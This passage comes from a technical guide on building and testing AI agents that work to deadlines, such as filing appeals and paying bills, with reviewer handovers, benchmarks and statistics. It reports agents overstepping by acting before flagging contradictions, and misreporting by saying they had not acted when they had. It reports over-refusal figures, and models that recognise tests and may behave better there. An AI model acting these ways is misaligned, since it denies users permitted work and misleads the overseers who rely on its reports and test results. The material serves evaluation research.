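A record of past approvals is no substitute for asking a person. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Someone who has approved 50 filings in a row may have read only the first few.

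Silence can also mean that the message never arrived. For agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover separately from how long they take to gain competent control. A deadline-bound agent can make the same distinction by asking for a quick acknowledgement and, if none comes, phoning the person or contacting someone else.

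### The latest time to ask

The 20% chance of no reply was an assumption, and published reply times are only a rough guide to the real figure. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users. Half of replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but the average reply time was over 19 hours because a few replies took very long. Replies took longer when messages arrived at night or on a weekend.

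An agent should expect slower replies than these, and sometimes none, because the reply times cover only answered messages between people who wrote to each other regularly. Kooti and colleagues also found that people answered a smaller share of their email on days when they received more of it.

People may take even longer to answer requests from AI agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The median wait was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because requests spent longer in a queue. A lawyer would presumably answer a question about a court deadline sooner than a volunteer reviews code, but the agent can't count on that.

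Suppose the lawyer who must approve the appeal leaves at noon on Thursday 24 December and returns at 9:00 on Monday the 28th. The time budget in the previous section puts the latest start for the filing at 21:15 that Monday. An agent that allowed 24 hours for a reply would send the question at 21:15 on Sunday, when the lawyer is away. The lawyer would first see it on Monday morning, with 12 hours and 15 minutes left, which is less than the 13.5-hour median for the later code reviews.

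The agent should therefore aim for an answer before the lawyer leaves. Allowing one working day for the lawyer and another for a backup person makes noon on Tuesday 22 December the latest time to ask:

| Los Angeles time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tue 22 December, 12:00 | Latest time to ask the lawyer |
| Wed 23 December, 12:00 | If there is no reply, ask the backup person too |
| Thu 24 December, 12:00 | Reply-by time |
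| Thu 24 December, 13:00 | If there is still no reply, carry out the authorised default |
| Mon 28 December, 09:00 | The lawyer returns |
| Mon 28 December, 21:15 | Latest start for the filing |

Filing on Thursday leaves the lawyer all of Monday to find and correct a mistake. If nobody has authorised a default action, the agent has to keep trying to reach someone until Monday evening, so it should get one authorised when it accepts the task.

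### A request that a person can check

The reviewer also has to be able to spot an error made several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. "File the notice on 28 December" can likewise look correct when the agent counted from the wrong event.

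Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
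| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the study had only 20 people per design. People took about 17 seconds longer to judge the best request than the worst, which is negligible compared with a wait of several hours.

These results also test the assumption that only 1% of actions are wrong after review. If 5% were wrong before review, the reviewer must catch four errors in five. Volunteers who saw the short description caught fewer than half. At their catch rate, 2.75% of actions would still be wrong, and the cost of the payment with "hold if no reply" would rise from 2,030 to 4,830. At the catch rate for the best design, the cost would be about 2,360.

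The cost formulas don't account for a reviewer stopping a correct action. With the best design, volunteers rejected 17 of the 120 legitimate requests. If a lawyer rejected the appeal filing at that rate and nobody corrected it in time, the expected cost of asking would rise by more than 21,000. A lawyer knows the case far better than the volunteers knew their scenarios, but one click on "no" still shouldn't be enough to lose an appeal. The agent should ask for a reason and make clear that not filing by 28 December gives up the appeal.

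Reviewers may also grow less careful. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster, but also made them more confident when they accepted an incorrect result.

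Time pressure may also make a reviewer's errors worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. Other studies of time pressure have had mixed results, but the risk is another reason to have the reviewer work out the last day before seeing the agent's answer.

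Suppose the agent finds that the lawyer filed a motion on 10 December and can't tell whether it restarts the appeal period. A useful request would contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to file the attached notice of appeal now |
| User's instruction | The original words, with the date |
| Candidate last days | 28 December if the motion does not restart the period; otherwise 30 days after the clerk enters the order on it |
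| Evidence | The docket entries for the judgment and the motion, and the relevant words of Rule 4 |
| Consequences | An unnecessary notice costs a fee and some work; a late one can end the appeal |
| Reply by | Thursday 24 December, 12:00 in Los Angeles (15:00 in New York) |
| If nobody replies | The agent files at 13:00 that day, under the user's authorisation of 1 December |

The evidence should link to the original documents, since the agent's summary may contain the mistake the reviewer needs to find. If the notice or the date changes after approval, the agent has to ask for approval again.

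### Steps that keep both options open

A smaller step can sometimes protect the user without settling which deadline is correct. Under Rule 4, a notice of appeal filed while a motion of this kind is pending takes effect once the court has dealt with the motion. Filing by 28 December therefore protects the user whichever candidate date is right. The user can normally withdraw the appeal later, but probably won't get the fee back.

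The agent can also ask a supplier or the court for more time, but it should keep preparing to meet the original deadline until it has the extension.

Extra time is worth most when the agent has no authority to act without a reply. If a step costing 100 cut the chance of no reply from 20% to 2%, the expected cost for the appeal with "hold if no reply" would fall from 38,066 to about 3,970. For the payment, it would rise slightly, from 2,030 to 2,148, because the late fee is too small to justify the cost of the step.

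Several short delays can be worse than one that is long enough. Scerri and colleagues mention an agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. An agent should work out how much time the reviewer needs and request all of it at once.

An agent can keep a booking reversible by reserving without paying or choosing a rate with free cancellation. The reservation then has its own expiry time, which the agent has to record as a new deadline. When one booking replaces another, the agent should secure the new one before cancelling the old.

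### Agents that notice too late

Models often act before pointing out a problem with their instructions. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and book another under contradictory instructions. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller without a flight.

The full benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should not.

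The models often had the information they needed. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool result. Models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly refused or asked in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved reading and reporting.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it took no wrong action but didn't make clear that it had stopped. Liu and colleagues treat this as the mildest kind of failure, but it may be one of the worst when there is a deadline, because the user believes the work is under way and has no reason to step in. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then said it had not or would not.

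Each model tried each task only once, and another model judged the replies. Newer models may do better, but better general performance doesn't guarantee it, since the models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably good at stopping when they should.

### Gates that hold too much

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), a benchmark from the company AgentDock, found almost the opposite. Each of its 106 scenarios describes the moment before a workplace action, such as sending a debt notice, and the model decides whether the action may proceed. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised work and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe work.

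Many of the wrongly held actions resembled a well-known scandal but included evidence that the risk had been addressed. One was a credit-limit increase that resembled the Apple Card bias controversy. All 30 combinations held it, even though signed checks showed that the decision was fair.

Wrong holds are far more common than wrong allows in every version of the results, but the exact rates depend on which labels and scenarios are used. The benchmark's creators set the original labels, and the majority view of three human raters matched 87.7% of them. With the raters' labels, the wrong-hold rate is 41.1% and the wrong-allow rate is 0.36%. Without the 17 scenarios in which the test software had added a risk warning by mistake, the rates are 19.4% and 1.25%.

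The two benchmarks give conflicting results even for the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between models don't explain the conflict. In AGENTABSTAIN, it completed 90.5% of the legitimate tasks but refused or asked in only 65.4% of the others. In SteerBench-Work, it allowed no unsafe action but wrongly held 36% to 41% of authorised ones, depending on the reasoning setting.

A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ. In AGENTABSTAIN, an agent has to notice a problem while working through several steps towards a goal. In SteerBench-Work, the model has no task to finish and receives the proposed action and the evidence together. Asking a question counts as holding. Its instructions also tell it to ask about risky actions, including "external", "sensitive" and "costly" ones, and many authorised actions fit that description.

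A separate model that checks each action might therefore catch problems that an agent misses while working on its task, but it would also stop a lot of correct work. Neither benchmark penalizes the delay. If the checker held 28.1% of correct filings, and a fifth of its questions went unanswered until the cut-off, about one correct filing in 18 would miss its deadline. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce wrong holds. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's from 80.4% to 44.6% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 16.1% to 33.9%.

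### Checkpoints in code

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, put three checks in the software between an agent and its tools. Before a tool call goes through:

- The constraint check confirms that every required field is present.
- The grounding check tries to confirm the facts that the action depends on, with up to five retries half a second apart.
- The commitment check asks a separate model whether the user has explicitly authorised this action. That model sees the conversation but not the agent's reasoning.

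When a call fails a check, the agent continues the task by asking for the missing detail, making one limited attempt to verify the uncertain fact, or handing the decision to a person.

The researchers tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. The agent should have stopped in the 120 hazardous scenarios, and it had everything it needed in the 24 safe ones. The table shows four of the models. Each cell lists the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, then the percentage of safe scenarios it completed.

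| Model | No safeguards | Written instructions only | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |

Written instructions to be careful made GPT-4o refuse nearly everything. It completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, although the user had authorised the action in each. With checkpoints, all seven models stopped in 87.5% to 90.8% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75.0% to 91.7% of safe ones. Llama completed fewer safe scenarios with checkpoints than without safeguards.

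Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the evidence preliminary. There are only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points. The scores for hazardous scenarios may be slightly too low because an agent that refused without calling a tool never reached the checks.

The design suits deadlines because a written policy determines which actions need approval, rather than the model. But none of the three checks accounts for the time left. For every action that a check can block, the developer should set a time by which the person must reply and specify what the agent is authorised to do if no reply comes. The commitment check also needs access to authorisations from earlier conversations. Otherwise it would block the appeal on 24 December, because the user gave permission in a conversation on 1 December.

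Code should release the filing only after the reply-by time has passed on the host system's clock. Otherwise, an agent that misread the date could trigger a default that the user meant to apply only if they didn't reply in time.

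## Building a test set for deadlines

If an agent misses a real appeal deadline, the user loses the appeal, so the developer has to find the agent's errors beforehand. Testing requires both short date questions, which the developer can run by the thousand, and full runs in which the agent works towards a cut-off on a simulated clock.

### List what the agent will meet

Suppose a firm's agent files federal appeals in California and New York, pays suppliers in London and Mumbai, and cancels software subscriptions whose terms use UTC. The developer can list the combinations of action, place and time zone that occurred in the past year's work, since most of the 60 possible combinations never occur, and note the counting rule, holiday calendar and governing time zone for each. The list should also include the locations of the user and the server.

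The test set should also cover the different ways dates appear in documents. In a small trial on immigration documents, Zhyrko and colleagues' tool missed some dates without warning, including one with a Dutch month name, some that gave only a month and year, and a second event on a date it had already listed.

### Compute the answers with separate code

For each combination, a short program picks a trigger event, a period and a rule, and computes the last day and the cut-off. Someone who didn't write the agent's date engine should write this program from the text of the rule, using a different date library and holiday source. If the program reused the agent's engine, the test would miss any rule that the engine misreads, which is a weakness of the tribunal sweep.

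The next step is to run the program on examples whose answers an authority has published. *Part 2 Application and Interpretation of the Rules*, from the civil procedure rules of England and Wales, gives the example of an application that needs at least three days' notice. If the hearing is on Friday 20 October, the last day to serve the notice is Monday 16 October. The rule counts "clear days", which exclude both the day of service and the day of the hearing. Code that subtracts three from 20 gives the 17th, which is a day late. The example doesn't state a year, so the tester must choose one when 20 October is a Friday, such as 2028.

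Court decisions supply more examples. In *Bowles*, 14 days from an order entered on 10 February 2004 ended on 24 February.

The program also has to recognise deadlines that need no counting. According to the committee note on the amended Civil Rule 6, the American counting rules apply only when someone has to compute a period. If a judge orders a party to file by Saturday 16 January 2027, the deadline is still that Saturday. A program that treated the date as the end of a computed period would skip the weekend and Martin Luther King Jr. Day and return Tuesday the 19th.

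A person still needs to read a sample of the generated answer keys, because they can contain errors like the faulty answers for repeated times in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*.

### Hard cases

Randomly chosen dates rarely expose the mistakes described in earlier sections, so the test set needs some cases chosen for the purpose:

| Case | Right answer | Wrong answer and its cause |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February: 14 days from Tue 15 February 2028 | Tue 29 February | Wed 1 March: no leap day |
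| Missing date: one month after 31 January 2027, in a contract that rounds down | Sun 28 February | Wed 3 March: software carried over the surplus days |
| Holiday observed on another day: 10 days before a US hearing on Thu 15 July 2027 | Fri 2 July | Mon 5 July: holiday list has only Sunday the 4th |
| Year-end: 14 days from a US judgment on Fri 18 December 2026 | Mon 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2026: kept the old year |
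| Clocks go forward: two days from 18:00 on Fri 12 March 2027 in New York | Sun 18:00 | Sun 19:00: added 48 hours |
| Clocks go back: 48 hours from 18:00 on Fri 5 November 2027 in New York | Sun 17:00 | Sun 18:00: added two days |
| Half-hour offset: 17:00 in Mumbai | 11:30 UTC | 12:00 UTC: dropped the half hour |
| Day or month first: "Pay by 03/04/2027", with no other clue | Ask, and work to 4 March meanwhile | 3 April: assumed the day comes first |
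| Session past midnight: opened on Sun 27 December 2026, user asks at 00:30 how long is left to appeal in Los Angeles | 23 hours 30 minutes | "It's due tomorrow": never reread the clock |
| Rule amended last month: Scottish breach of contract on 8 November 2026 | 7 February 2027 | 7 May 2027: used the six-month limit that began a day later |

Nearly all the wrong answers are too late. An agent that also cancels services needs test cases where the likely mistake is acting too early.

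The July case depends on how the rules define a holiday. U.S. Courts' *Amendment to Rule 6*, which added Juneteenth to the list, refers to "the day set aside by statute for observing" each holiday, and includes any other day that the President or Congress declares a holiday. Independence Day falls on a Sunday in 2027 and federal offices observe it the following Monday, so a backward count has to continue past both days.

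Some of these answers will change. If Congress makes daylight saving time permanent, clocks won't go back in November 2027 and the right answer will be 18:00. Regenerating the key after each change in the law or the time zone database takes minutes, whereas someone would have to find and correct handwritten answers one by one.

The last case also needs replacing whenever a newer amendment appears, because it is meant to test a rule newer than the model's training text. Older amendments are still useful for checking whether a system applies outdated rules. According to a committee note on the federal civil rules, a 2016 change ended the three extra days for replying to papers served electronically, so a system that still adds them is using the earlier rule. A 2009 U.S. Courts notice quotes a judge as saying that under the counting method that ended that year, "ten days always lasts at least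 fourteen days". If a system now returns 14 days or more for a ten-day period, and holidays don't explain it, it is probably using that method.

### Boundary sweeps

A boundary sweep moves one date a day at a time across a deadline. In the Los Angeles appeal, the tester can keep the judgment on 25 November 2026, move the filing date through seven days and ask each time whether the notice is on time:

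| Filing date | Correct system | System that puts the deadline a day late |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 25 December | On time | On time |
| Sat 26 December | On time | On time |
| Sun 27 December | On time | On time |
| Mon 28 December | On time | On time |
| Tue 29 December | Late | **On time** |
| Wed 30 December | Late | Late |
| Thu 31 December | Late | Late |

Both systems change their answer once, so the test has to check the day of the change as well as the number of changes. A single change on the wrong day suggests a miscount, while several changes, like those in the direct answers from the tribunal sweep, suggest that the system is reading the case differently each time.

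The faulty system gets six of the seven answers right. If the filing dates extended 30 days on either side of the deadline, it would get 60 of 61 right, or 98.4%. If every filing were at least two days from the deadline, it would score 100%. A score based only on "on time" or "late" therefore depends mostly on how far the test cases are from the deadline.

The test should score the last day, the cut-off, the trigger event and the rule separately. Checking the last day exposes the faulty system above on its first answer. Checking the event and the rule catches cases where two errors cancel out and produce the right date.

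The sweep must include a filing date that falls on the deadline itself. The generated questions in the tribunal study used filing dates one, three, four and seven days either side of the deadline, but none on it. A system that wrongly treats a filing on the last day as late would still give the right verdict on all of those questions.

Moving the judgment date instead of the filing date tests the counting more thoroughly, but it requires changes to the documents. Zhyrko and colleagues moved all the earlier events in the story by the same number of days and left the later court dates alone. They rejected any text that still contained the original date, because a model could have found it in a letter and used it. In November, 30 days and one month give the same deadline, so the sweep should also cover other months.

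The same method works for hours and minutes. For the appeal, filings at 23:58, 23:59, 00:00 and 00:01 in Los Angeles show whether the system applies the cut-off in the right time zone.

### Checks that need no answer key

Real case files are harder to use because someone has to work out the correct deadline for each. But even without the correct deadlines, a tester can check whether a system's answers are consistent when the question changes in a known way.

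The simplest change is the date format. "25 November 2026" and "2026-11-25" must give the same deadline. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this idea to whole tasks in areas such as scheduling and travel. Its light changes swap synonyms, reformat dates and reorder constraints, while stronger ones add irrelevant details or correct the request partway through.

Moving every date by a whole week should move the deadline by exactly seven days, because the weekdays stay the same. For example, a 14-day period from Tuesday 12 January 2027 ends on Tuesday 26 January, and one from 19 January ends on Tuesday 2 February. Holidays can change that gap. If the court had entered the Los Angeles judgment a week earlier, the last day would have been Friday 18 December, ten days before the actual deadline of the 28th. The tester's code should leave out pairs in which a holiday or a rule change affects only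 one of the two dates.

A third check is to request the same fact in two forms. If a system gives 28 December as the last day, on 10 December it must also give 18 as the number of days remaining. The type of contradiction can show where the problem is. When Zhyrko and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 related questions separately, its contradictions all involved the dates or the subtraction, and its verdict was always consistent with its count of days late.

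A later event should also never produce an earlier deadline under the same rule. This check catches software that carries surplus days into March, as Coreutils does. A system that always counts from the wrong event can still pass all these checks.

### A clock that runs while the agent works

The developer needs a sandbox to test whether an agent finishes in time, because date questions don't measure that. A sandbox is a closed copy of the agent's working environment, with a simulated portal, inbox and calendar. The main design choice is when its clock advances.

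One option is to make each action take a fixed amount of simulated time. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates all of 2026 this way for agents that run online shops. The working day lasts from 08:00 to 18:00, and almost every tool call takes up some of it. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, shipping orders takes 20 and writing to a supplier takes 30. After 18:00 the clock jumps to 08:00 the next morning. The simulator then cancels any order that has missed its two-day shipping deadline, and the shop's reputation falls. Because the customers and prices follow fixed rules, two runs with the same actions end with the same amount of money.

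Each of 18 models ran the year five times. Cancelled orders clustered in the first and last two weeks, when agents had not yet started shipping or had already stopped. A test of one ordinary month would probably have missed this. Agents also failed to withdraw money when they needed it. A shop went bankrupt after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance, which happened in 10 of the 90 runs. Across all runs, shops had a negative balance on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the shop's platform wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall.

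E-Commerce Bench is a good model for a simulated calendar, but its two-day limit doesn't test legal counting rules, and the agent's thinking takes no simulated time. An agent could reason for an hour before a ten-minute action, and the simulated clock would advance only ten minutes.

An agent's thinking time can make it fail time-sensitive tasks, as tests that ran the same tasks with and without counting that time show. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated smartphone whose clock kept running while the model generated text. One task was to ask colleagues who would order a cab, then order it if nobody had answered after three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed none of the time-sensitive tasks, but 34.4% when the simulator ignored its thinking time. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both are 2025 models, but the problem has persisted.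 *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol on simple video games. It beat a much faster model called Jev in five of six games when the games paused during each response, but averaged 1.5 points out of 100 to Jev's 13.5 when they kept running. A delay of seconds matters in these games but rarely in an appeal, so the effect on filing would be much smaller until the last minutes before the deadline.

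With a clock that only runs in real time, one test of the appeal would take 34 days. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a clock that runs in real time while the agent or one of its tools is busy and jumps to the next scheduled event when nothing is happening, so a month takes hours. On Gaia2 scenarios, its results differed from the original system's about as often as two runs of the original differed from each other, so the jumps don't seem to distort the outcome.

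The simulator *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events and returns only information that was available by the simulated time. A simulated docket should likewise hide entries dated after the simulated time. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), another simulator, an incoming message wakes an idle agent, and a reviewer's reply should do the same in a deadline test.

The agent must not be able to read the answer key. Jung and colleagues run the agent under a separate user account that cannot open the files with the answers and the grading code.

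### Things that go wrong at the worst time

Many fault tests pick tool calls at random and make them fail. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses fixed seeds so that every system it compares gets faults on the same schedule. With a 10% chance of a fault at each step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one. But few of these faults would occur just before a cut-off, so a deadline test should also schedule faults at set times.

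**The portal fails at 23:50.** An agent that follows the schedule in the section on submitting already has a receipt, while one that waits until the last moment misses the deadline. The tester should then move the failure earlier. If the portal is down from 23:10 to 23:30, the first submission at 23:15 fails and the retry at 23:40 should succeed. In another version, the portal files the notice but its reply never arrives, and the agent passes if the docket contains exactly one notice. The tester should also vary the type of failure. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which based its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects, distinguishes permanent, temporary and intermittent failures.

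If neither the lawyer nor the backup person replies, and the user has authorised filing in that case, the agent should file the notice at 13:00 on 24 December.

**A document changes the trigger event.** On 21 December the clerk corrects the docket to show that the court entered the judgment on 24 November, not the 25th. Day 30 is now Thursday 24 December, a working day, so the deadline is four days earlier. The agent has to notice the correction, recompute the date and send its request to the lawyer sooner.

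A tool can return old information without an error, and this kind of failure is easy to overlook. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents working with real tools, then replayed the runs with a fault such as a timeout or a week-old value. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. The agents seldom crashed and more often used the wrong information with confidence. Replaying the same fault after a repair shows whether the repair worked.

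Code should grade these runs by checking what the agent did, not only what it reported. Froger and colleagues compared two graders with human judgements of 450 runs. A language model alone agreed with the human judgements 72% of the time. A grader that checked every action that changed something, and used a language model only for free text, agreed 98% of the time. This second grader allows some tolerance in timing, but a deadline test cannot allow any after the cut-off.

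### Pairs that differ in one fact

An agent that asks about everything would pass every test case in which it should hold off on acting. Each of these cases therefore needs a matching case in which the agent should act. The AGENTABSTAIN benchmark by Liu and colleagues pairs cases this way, and an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

| Task | The agent should act | The agent should hold |
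|---|---|---|
| File the appeal after no reply | The user's authorisation still stands | The user withdrew it on 23 December |
| Pay a bill due on 03/04/2027 | The letter also mentions 25/03/2027, so the day comes first | The letter has no other date |
| Cancel health insurance | The new policy starts when the old one ends | The new policy starts a week later |
| Pay a supplier | The bank details match earlier invoices | The bank details are new |

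The two versions should differ only in the fact in the table. Otherwise a difference in the agent's behaviour may come from the wording. To pass the version in which it should hold off, the agent must not take the irreversible action, and it must ask the right person a clear question while there is still time for them to answer.

### What the sandbox leaves out

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own runs into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to identify most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The model made these judgements afterwards, when asked,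 so they don't show that it was thinking about being tested while it worked.

Some evidence links suspicion of being tested with better behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The runs may have differed in other ways. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other research, which is mixed. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on some open models' answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning can't rule out that they did.

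An agent can recognise a deadline test if the portal always fails ten minutes before midnight, or if every date in the case file is close to a deadline. It can also notice that the clock is simulated. Jung and colleagues use a tool called libfaketime, which changes the time that programs get from the operating system, but a live website would still show the real date. An agent that sees both dates might recognise the test, or it might use the real date, and the tester would then blame the agent for an error that the sandbox caused. Testers can catch this by searching the run's records for the real date.

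Basing tests on real work makes them harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. GPT-5.2 judged these runs to be tests only about as often as it did real use. Tools were harder to imitate. The researchers had a language model simulate the tools for OpenAI's own coding agents, then had a second model try to pick the real run from a pair. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, the matching files, past tool replies and read-only access to live services.

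A developer can do something similar with past appeals by removing the names, setting the clock to the original dates and replaying the portal's recorded replies. But even a good simulation can give the wrong failure rate. Williams and colleagues underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4, in real use, would calculate with a browser while acting as if it had searched the web. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

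A simulated court also includes only the outages, closures and late documents that its designer thought of. So when the agent nearly misses a deadline in real use, the developer should add that case to the test set, along with a boundary sweep around the deadline.

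## Judging from the results whether to deploy

The tests in the last section produce counts of right and wrong answers. A developer has to use these counts to decide whether the agent may handle real deadlines, and average accuracy is a poor guide.

Suppose a law firm gives the agent 50 deadlines a month and it gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so most months contain at least one wrong deadline. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance that all 50 are right is about 95%. But real errors are often not independent. An outdated holiday list may do no harm for months and then cause errors in every deadline that falls near the missing holiday.

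The same multiplication applies within a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, each extra step cut the success rate by about the same proportion. An agent that gets each of ten dependent steps right 99% of the time completes only about 90% of its tasks. The developer should therefore score whole filings, from reading the docket to checking the receipt. The best model on short tasks may also not be the best on long ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks with 94.9% but fourth on very long ones with 66.7%.

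### Success on every run

An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same cases each time. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated runs of a task. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits work that someone can retry, so it doesn't suit filing appeals, which nobody can retry after missing the deadline.

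Suppose two agents both average 90%. Agent A always succeeds on nine cases in ten and always fails on the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding on every case. Over eight runs, pass^k, the chance that every run of a case succeeds, averages 90% for A and 0.9^8, or 43%, for B. The developer can use tests to find the cases A fails on and send those to a person. This doesn't work for B because it could fail on any case, so none are safe to leave to it.

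To estimate pass^k for one task, the tester takes all possible groups of k runs and finds the share that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 is 55%. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim:

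| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | Not given here | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | Not given here | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on nearly half, so it resembles agent A. Qwen is closer to agent B. Many of the failed runs ended without an error message after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a developer who counted only crashes would have missed these failures.

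### What a clean result proves

An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass 300 independent tests in a row 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Passing all 300 therefore rules out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact test counts as 299 and 2,995 and credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

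One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 tests with no failures, the fix worked on those cases. That result is weak evidence about new cases, which need new tests.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is reason to think that real use resembles the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) say in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more runs don't help with this.

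The agent should get every hard case right. But the hard cases and boundary sweeps from the last section are deliberately unlike ordinary work, so the developer should estimate the error rate from a random sample of the firm's past matters.

### Why near-copies count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. The 427 shifted cases in the tribunal study by Zhyrko and colleagues came from only seven rulings, and a model that misreads a ruling will probably get many of its 61 versions wrong. A standard correction estimates how many independent tests such a set is worth:

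effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number in each group of related tests, and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical results). The divisor is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish (1965) and notes that using the average group size for m works reasonably well when groups differ in size.

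If ρ is 0.8, the design effect for the tribunal cases is 1 + 60 × 0.8 = 49, so the 427 cases are equivalent to about nine independent ones. With no failures in nine independent tests, the error rate could still be as high as about 28%. The 0.8 is an assumption, and if ρ were 0.1, the cases would be equivalent to 61 independent ones. We can't estimate ρ from a result with no failures, because there is no variation to measure. Kaur also warns that the correction is approximate when used this way, so the 28% is a rough figure.

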